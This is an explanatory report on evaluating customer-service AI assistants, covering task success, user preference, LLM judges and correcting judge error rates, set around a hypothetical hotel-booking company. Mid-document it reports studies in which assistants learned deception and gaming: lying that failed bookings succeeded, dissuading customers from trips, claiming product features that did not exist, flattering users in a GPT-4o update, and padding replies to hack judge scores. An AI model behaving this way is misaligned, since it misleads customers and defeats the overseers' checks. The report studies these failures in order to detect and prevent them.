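| Labels and both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

Training Llama on the sentiment reward alone produced the highest simulated-user sentiment and the lowest task success, which fell by 5.4 points. The paper marks only improvements as significant, but if the dialogues are independent, the 95% margin for a difference in success is about ±2.5 points, so chance doesn't easily explain the fall. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user can react well to a reply even when its information is invented or incomplete. The rise in concept errors fits that explanation.

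With Phi, the same reward raised success from 47.2% to 49.8%, which the paper marks as a significant improvement. Training on sentiment therefore doesn't always damage task success. Phi may have improved because it was the weaker system and had more to gain from any kind of training. The researchers suggest that sentiment-only training is unstable and that different base models exploit the reward in different ways. The table has only one result per version, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

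Using both rewards gave the highest success rate with either base model. Most of the gain in success probably comes from the success reward, because adding the sentiment reward raised success by only 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi, both within the margin. With Phi, sentiment was slightly lower when the sentiment reward was added (0.316 against 0.324). With Llama, using both rewards is still much safer than using sentiment alone, because it kept some of the gain in sentiment without the loss in success.

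### What real users and LLM judges made of LUSTER

Feng and colleagues also asked paid crowd workers to complete assigned tasks with LUSTER, with its base version, and with EmoLoop, an older emotion-aware system. The workers said whether they had received everything they needed and rated how they felt after the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Ratings | Perceived success | Sentiment |
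|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 0.826 | 3.86 |
| LUSTER, base version | 98 | 0.878 | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 99 | 0.909 | 4.22 |

The paper reports significance only against EmoLoop, marking LUSTER as significantly better on both perceived success and sentiment, and LUSTER's base version as significantly better on perceived success. The base version's result is doubtful, since a standard test for independent ratings gives a z of only about 1.0. The paper marks no significant difference between LUSTER and its base version, which is the comparison that matters for emotion and reward training. LUSTER leads its base version by 3.1 points on perceived success, with a 95% margin of about ±8.6, and by 0.17 on sentiment, with a margin of about ±0.25 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9. Both leads are within their margins, so neither establishes that people prefer LUSTER to its base version.

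The trial also can't isolate the effect of the sentiment reward, because LUSTER differs from its base version in the emotion labels and both rewards. No crowd worker used the version trained on sentiment alone, so nobody knows whether real users would have liked it as much as the simulated user did.

The logs show how the full training changed the system's manner. LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of its dialogues, against 53.1% for the base version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, against 10.2%. Some of the questions helped, because the workers wrote much less than the simulated user did. One worker opened with just "Train." Other questions were pointless. After one worker had the information and typed "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked what day they wanted to travel.

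Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, then compared LUSTER with its base version over 500 simulated dialogues. Both preferred LUSTER, GPT-4o-mini by the larger margin. But the prompt told them to consider the system's "emotional performance" along with success and informativeness, and suggested language diversity as another criterion. The judges were thus partly scoring the quality that the training had rewarded. The comparison also included dialogues in which one or both systems failed, so LUSTER's higher success rate may account for some of its wins.

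One published pair of dialogues shows a smaller version of the hotel problem. Both systems found the right train and gave its travel time, and the simulated user's sentiment was the same at every turn. GPT-4o-mini still preferred LUSTER, because LUSTER had mentioned that 19 trains matched and had given the train's number. If that explanation is accurate, the judge was responding to detail rather than warmth. A traveller might want the train number, but the count of 19 was little use before the system had the departure point.

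### Training on what customers say

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B as a booking assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated customers. The booking tool returned an error that the customers couldn't see. Customers tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

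The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking customers out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also helped it avoid bad ratings and was harder to recognise than the lies.

Final-state scoring wouldn't necessarily have caught either behaviour. When the tool fails, the database stays the same whether the assistant admits the failure, lies about it or changes the subject. A company that trains on customer ratings needs a check that compares the assistant's claims with the tool log. All the customers here were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach an assistant to lie, but not how often that would happen with real customers.

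In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping advisers on feedback from a simulated customer, then tested them on 200 people. One adviser's customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, while the other's gave it after learning whether the product met their needs. In the test, each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked one of the advisers about three products. Participants rated the adviser after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers found out whether the product was suitable.

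| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. A survey straight after the conversation would have shown a tie, even though the first adviser left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. It had learned to claim features that products didn't have. The participants chose their questions from a short menu and read replies written in advance, so the exact figures may not apply to free conversation. The size of the gap is still a good reason for the travel company, if it uses ratings at all, to reward an assistant based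 on the ratings customers give after their stay.

User approval also misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, released in late April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it. One of several changes in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

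The release tests repeated the error. Automatic evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users that tracked measures including thumbs up and down. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because users had responded well. It began restoring the old version within days. People seek advice and reassurance from a general assistant like GPT-4o far more than from a booking system, so a hotel assistant has fewer chances to do this kind of harm. The travel company could still make the same mistake if it trained B on customer ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether B was ready.

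### Training on a judge's score

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate human speakers, with a small LLM judge, Qwen2.5-3B, scoring its replies. The model instead learned to write very long replies, repeat details that both sides already knew, and ask unnecessary clarifying questions. Adding a reward for suitable length led to other tricks that raised the score. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge that the researchers had found too expensive to use in training.

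Those habits resemble assistant B's. If B's developers trained it on an LLM judge's scores, some of its lead in the travel company's test may come from that training, especially if the two judges share biases. The company should ask both suppliers which rewards they used.

A second judge can help detect the problem during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on the scores of a biased judge, such as one that favours answers that praise themselves, while an unbiased judge scored the same answers. At first the training could look successful by both judges' scores. Later, the biased judge's scores kept rising while the unbiased judge's levelled off or fell. This didn't happen in two other settings, probably because the model rarely produced the behaviour that the judge overrated and so had little chance to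 learn it. A company has no judge it knows to be unbiased, but it can track human labels or completed bookings in the same way.

Judge scores can be useful when they are only part of the reward. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained assistants at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to handle complaints about late or damaged food. The full reward combined a simulated customer's final satisfaction, an LLM judge's score for each turn, and a penalty that grew when the assistant gave out vouchers in more than 30% of dialogues. These are the results for their smaller model on the harder set of customers:

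| Reward | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Logic (0 to 12) | Dialogues with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 2.42 | 10.21 | 41.2% |
| Satisfaction and judge, no voucher penalty | 2.60 | – | 38.8% |
| All three | 2.74 | 10.07 | 30.8% |

The version trained only on the judge's score had the most logical dialogues but the least satisfied customers, and gave away the most vouchers. It still raised satisfaction without adding to the cost when compared with an assistant trained only to imitate good dialogues, which scored 2.00 for satisfaction and gave vouchers in 41.7% of dialogues. The differences among the three versions are small, and every customer was simulated.

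The full reward didn't damage performance on other tasks either. On τ²-bench, which wasn't used in training, the larger model completed 47.4% of retail tasks, up from 44.7% before training, and 28.0% of airline tasks, up from 16.0%. The airline gain is six tasks out of 50.

Developers also have a financial reason to let the simulated customer do the scoring. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulated users that rate each reply before answering it. For training general assistants, these ratings worked about as well as a separate judge's and cut the computation by more than half. But they correlated at only 0.39 to 0.45 with reference ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from real chat logs. An assistant could therefore raise such ratings in many ways that real users wouldn't appreciate.

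### Training on success alone

A success metric doesn't reward conversational qualities it doesn't measure, so training on it may weaken them. This effect was slight in LUSTER. With Llama, sentiment was almost the same with the success reward as in the version with emotion labels but no rewards, while concept errors rose from 1.50% to 1.89%.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, found a larger cost with an agent for coding and web research. Simulated users gave it vague requests and had preferences about the conversation, such as wanting all questions at the start. The table gives the agent's task score and how often it followed those preferences when it asked anything, both out of 100:

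| Reward | Coding: task | Coding: preferences | Research: task | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 64.8 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 48.2 |
| Success, user effort and preferences | 56.3 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 76.9 |

Training on success alone made the agent better at its tasks but worse at respecting users' wishes. Adding the other two rewards reversed that decline with almost no loss in task performance. A hotel assistant trained only on completed bookings could also come to disregard users' wishes, for example by asking for every detail again because repetition prevents errors.

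Thirty-three people with programming experience then used three agents on 100 coding problems each. The agent trained on all three rewards solved 71% of the problems and the original model solved 70%, but users gave the trained agent a higher overall rating, 3.75 against 3.45 out of 5. Like the hotel judge, they preferred one of two systems with nearly equal success, although some complained that the trained agent asked too many questions. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems, but users rated it 3.79, about the same as the trained agent.

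## Choosing between the systems and reporting the choice

The travel company now has to choose between assistants A and B. Both complete 85% of the test bookings, but the judge prefers B, and B's warmth seems to explain most of that preference. The right next step depends on what the company wants an assistant for.

### Three views of what should count

One view is that systems should be chosen by task success and compliance with the service rules, with preference used only to break ties. Customers use a booking assistant to get a booking, but they can approve of a conversation that fails to produce one. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people independently rate 150 τ²-bench dialogues. Of the dialogues rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict success. One dialogue that broke off mid-task scored 0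 for success but received 4.6 out of 7 from the raters. Two LLM judges matched the raters closely (correlations of 0.85 and 0.83), so a company that validated either judge only against human satisfaction would have trusted it.

However, the raters only read the dialogues, whereas a customer whose refund never arrives will eventually notice. This supports a second view, taken by PARADISE, that user satisfaction is the final aim and task success is one cause of it. A success metric is only a developer's estimate of what customers need, and the estimate can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes a τ²-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written but got the customer a better result.

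The weakness of this view is that satisfaction depends on when the company asks, as the experiment with shopping advisers showed. Even a rating given after the stay won't reflect costs to anyone else, since a customer who gets a refund that breaks the rules will probably be delighted.

A third view is that success and preference are separate qualities that should never be combined into one score. The best evidence for it comes from *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,620 conversations in which a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-up requests. Across nine models, the rankings by dialogue quality and by task success had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score (0.817 out of 1) but the second-lowest success rate (56.3%). Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on quality (0.809) but succeeded on 69.6% of requests.

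The quality score in that study also shows how a merged score can mislead. It weighted correctness at 0.30 and efficiency at 0.20, but efficiency had the larger effect on the total because the models differed more in efficiency. Their efficiency scores ranged over 0.26 points and their correctness scores over only 0.16, so efficiency could move the total by 0.053 and correctness by 0.047.

Even if it keeps the scores separate, the company still needs a rule for which assistant to buy when one does better on task success and another on preference.

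### Three decision rules on the same numbers

Suppose the company is considering four other assistants. Success means a correct final state with no serious breach of the service rules. Preference is the share of customers who prefer the assistant to the company's current one.

| Assistant | Success | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| C | 91% | 40% |
| D | 85% | 60% |
| E | 85% | 45% |
| F | 78% | 70% |

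The choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest success; preference decides only between assistants within 3 points | C |
| Pass mark of 80% success, then highest preference | D |
| Weighted sum, 50% success and 50% preference | F (74.0, with D at 72.5) |
| Weighted sum, 70% success and 30% preference | D (77.5, with C at 75.7) |
| Weighted sum, 80% success and 20% preference | C (80.8, with D at 80.0) |
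| Two-axis comparison | C, D or F |

In a two-axis comparison, the company plots success against preference and discards any assistant that another matches or beats on both. D succeeds as often as E and customers like it more, so the company can drop E without deciding how to weigh preference against success. It can't use this comparison to choose among C, D and F.

A weighted sum always produces a winner, but it hides how much success is traded for preference. With equal weights, F's 10-point lead over D in preference outweighs its 7-point deficit in success. At 10,000 requests a month, the company would be accepting 700 more failures in return for a nicer manner, which it might not agree to if the trade were stated that way. The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Preference varies more than success among these four systems, so it dominates an equal-weight sum of raw percentages.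 If the company first divides each score by its standard deviation, as PARADISE does, equal weights favour D instead of F.

The pass mark has a different weakness, as a small difference near the mark can determine which system is chosen. With 300 tasks, the 95% interval for F's success rate is about 73% to 83%, so its true rate might be above 80%. The interval for D is about 81% to 89%. The company could require the whole interval to lie above the mark, as D's does. The choice also depends on where the mark is set. On the measured rates, a mark of 75% would select F and one of 88% would select C. The company should therefore set the mark before seeing the results, based on how serious a failure would be.

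If a judge rather than a program counts the failures, the failure threshold has to be adjusted for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the adjustment. Suppose the company tolerates a failure rate of 20%, and its judge flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. The judge would then flag 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.20 = 26% of the dialogues of an assistant that fails exactly 20% of the time, so the company should compare the share of dialogues flagged with 26%.

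For an assistant that completes definite tasks, the best default is to set a pass mark for task success and let preference decide among the assistants that meet it. This prevents warmth from making up for failed tasks. The strict success-first rule would choose C, which most customers like less than the present assistant. Its extra six points of task success may or may not justify that.

Any of these rules can also pick a winner when the difference between systems is only noise. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) counts one agent as better than another only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference reaches a stated practical margin, 2 points by default. Among the top ten agents on a coding leaderboard, 39 of the 45 pairs failed that test. The source of the labels can matter as much as the rule. On a benchmark of web agents,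 experts' labels ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge ranked GPT-4o first.

### Evaluators that combine fixed checks with a judge

The same choice between pass marks and weights arises in grading a single dialogue. Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: the weighted total must reach a threshold, every grader must pass, or a mixture of the two. In its example, an assistant handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Programs check that the refund went through, that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the amount was at most $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge checks for empathy, a clear explanation and agreement with the policy the assistant looked up.

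With a weighted total, empathy could partly offset a missing refund. If every grader must pass, a correct refund that took eleven turns would fail. A mixture of the two suits this task better. The refund, the identity check and the limit would be required, and tone and length would add points to the score.

The guide recommends programs wherever they can do the job, LLM judges where the task needs flexibility, and people to check the judges. It suggests using a separate judge for each quality, as Google's guidance does, and letting each judge answer "Unknown". It warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the developers didn't expect. The warning doesn't rule out checking for steps that the service rules require.

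*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) derives an overall pass from several verdicts instead of asking a judge for one. A conversation passes if all of these hold:

- the assistant completed the task, transferred the customer appropriately, or correctly recognised that the request was out of scope;
- it scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow;
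- it did not invent an action.

The rule is fixed, so a high score for communication can't make up for an invented action. But a judge supplies all three verdicts, and if it accepts a false "your refund is on its way" as true, the conversation will pass.

ToolTurns runs a program on each request before an LLM judge assesses it. The program fails the request if the tools returned only placeholder text, such as a description of what a tool is for, and no data. The judge assesses everything else. The program decided only 20 of 70,740 requests and changed no model's success rate by more than 0.03 percentage points, so the benchmark's success rate depends almost entirely on the judge. The judge's success verdicts agreed fairly well with human labels (a kappa of 0.68, against 0.53 for the quality scores), but the judge, GPT-OSS, was also one of the nine models under test.

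The design is sensible, but how well it protects depends on what the fixed checks cover. For the hotel assistants, a check for placeholder text would catch very little. Comparing the final database with the correct booking would catch far more, and the one-bit write check would catch forbidden cancellations.

### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If the company chooses by preference, it needs to know what customers prefer, and the judge's win rate only estimates that. In the first round, the judge preferred B in 180 of the 285 pairs it decided, or 63.2%. In the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, the cue-adapting system had the same win rate, 60 / (60 + 35) = 63.2%.

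Let π be the share of pairs in which users prefer B, with ties left out. Let a be the judge's hit rate when users prefer B, and b its hit rate when they prefer A. The judge picks B when it is right about a pair that B won and when it is wrong about a pair that A won, so its win rate for B is

w = aπ + (1 − b)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (w + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

This is an old correction for errors in medical screening tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges. With w = 0.632, two plausible sets of hit rates lead to opposite conclusions:

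| Hit rate when users prefer B | Hit rate when users prefer A | Users who prefer B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 68% | ±16 points |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 46% | ±21 points |

In the second row, the judge misses nearly half of the pairs in which users prefer A, which inflates B's win rate enough to reverse the result. A single agreement figure, such as the 76.3% between judges and annotators in the personality study, isn't enough to detect this because the formula uses both hit rates.

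The margins come from the variance that Lee and colleagues derive:

[w(1 − w)/n + π²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − π)²b(1 − b)/m₂] / (a + b − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of pairs the judge decided (285), m₁ is the number of human-labelled pairs in which people preferred B, and m₂ is the number in which they preferred A (100 each in this example). The raw win rate has a margin of only ±5.6 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's errors. As the hit rates approach those of a coin toss, a + b − 1 approaches zero and the margin of the corrected win rate grows without limit.

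The formula relies on three assumptions:

- the people who supply the labels want what the company's customers want;
- the pairs are independent;
- the judge has the same hit rates on the labelled pairs as on the pairs in the test.

If the 200 human labels are a random sample of the test's pairs, the company may not need the formula, because counting those labels would give a margin of about ±7 points. Lee and colleagues found that, on votes from Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a count of the same number of human labels, though a judge was accurate enough on another benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also tested the correction on real win rates and got intervals 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 points for prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo uses.

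A company can apply the correction without collecting new labels if it reuses those from an earlier comparison, but that is when the third assumption is most likely to fail. For example, a judge might have hit rates of 0.80 and 0.72 on last year's two plain assistants but 0.85 and 0.55 once one of them is made warmer. If the company used the old rates, it would report 68% when the true figure was 46%.

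Errors of this kind occur in real data. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reusing the judge's error rates from an older version of a coding agent raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

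The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the dialogues from the systems being compared. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated four agents whose dialogues differed in ways that affected the judge. Correcting all four with one set of error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the estimate for one agent was off by 24.5 points on average. Adding a random human audit kept this bias below 0.3 points for every agent. Because this was partly a simulation, the exact figures matter less than the reason the audit helped, which is that a company that controls which dialogues people label doesn't have to assume the judge makes the same errors on every system.

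### Applying the rule to three services

Refunds that cannot be reversed need the strictest standard, so the choice between systems should depend on how often each assistant pays refunds the rules forbid. Satisfaction ratings may favor the wrong system, because customers like receiving refunds. The 300 hotel tasks can't measure this error either, since they contain no forbidden refunds.

Suppose the company writes 300 refund requests that the assistant should refuse. A refuses all of them and B grants six. If A's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct refusals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company has reasonable evidence that A's rate is below 1%. B's measured rate is 2%. If the company's limit is 1%, it should choose A, whatever B's win rate is. It should also test that A completes legitimate refunds, since an assistant that refuses every request would pass the first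 test. Because A sometimes skips confirmations, the software should block any refund the customer hasn't confirmed.

For a routine booking, people's preference can decide between the assistants once both meet a minimum success rate. The customer or the service desk can usually correct a mistake before the stay, so the company might set the minimum at 80% correct bookings, which A and B both meet. The company also has to specify which errors count as failures. Its rereading implied that about 32% of A's tied successes and 25% of B's contained some task-relevant error, so both assistants would be rejected if every error counted. A more practical rule would require the right room, dates and price, and treat a wrong detail about breakfast as a fault for the supplier to fix.

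The company should then count human preferences in a random sample of pairs. If 68% of 200 labels favour B, it should choose B. If 46% do, an even split is within the margin of error of ±7 points, and the company can decide based on A's shorter dialogues or a lower price. It could also ask A's supplier for a warmer tone, as the rewriting test suggests, and repeat the comparison.

In a service that people can abandon, the assistant's manner affects success itself. Suppose the company also wants an assistant that suggests trips to people who are only browsing. It sends 1,000 visitors to each assistant at random:

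| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who stay until the end | 700 | 850 |
| Visitors who find a trip they want | 595 | 680 |
| Success among those who stay | 85% | 80% |
| Success among all who start | 59.5% | 68% |

A looks better if the company counts only completed conversations, but B helps 8.5 more people in every hundred who start (with a 95% margin of error of about ±4). The company should decide by success among everyone who starts, which favours B. A judge's preference can help the company choose which assistants to try, but it doesn't show who will leave before finishing. A simulated customer may not show this either, because it normally continues until its task is finished. The company also shouldn't decide by time spent in conversation, because that might reward an assistant that keeps people talking without finding them a trip.

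### What to report

A reader who sees only "85% each, and the judge prefers B" can't tell whether the choice was sound. A short report should include the following, shown here with the hotel figures from the earlier tests:

- **Success, with an interval.** Both assistants completed 255 of 300 tasks. The difference is 0, with a 95% interval of ±3.9 points for paired tasks. The report should define success and give the number of dialogues the grader actually scored.
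- **Preference, with counts and an interval.** After judging in both orders, B had 150 wins and A had 84, with 66 ties or split verdicts. B's win rate without ties is 64%, ±6 points. The report should say whether this figure is raw or corrected.
- **The judge.** This means the exact model, the full prompt, the number of calls per dialogue and the settings. Im, for instance, reports a temperature of 0.4 (a setting that controls randomness).
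- **Ties and order.** The report should say whether the judge could call a tie, how the company counted ties, and whether the judge saw each pair in both orders or in one random order.
- **Human agreement.** The report should give the number of labels, who supplied them, how they chose the pairs, and how often they agreed with one another. It should list the judge's two hit rates separately, with intervals. If the hit rates come from other systems, it should say so.
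- **What the judge could see.** The report should say whether the judge had the service rules, the tool calls and the correct result, and whether the software shortened any of the material, as it did for Im's judge. A reader needs these details to know which errors the judge could have caught.
- **The decision rule.** The company should record the pass mark, the smallest difference that matters and the number of labels it plans to collect before it sees any results.

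Keeping to the planned number of labels matters because checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks clear produces false confidence. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 simulated dialogues, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A company that wants to check as it goes needs wider intervals designed for repeated checks.

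If the judge's hit rates are poor or differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable answer. For the hotel assistants, that might mean reporting that both passed the 80% mark but that the test did not show which one customers prefer.
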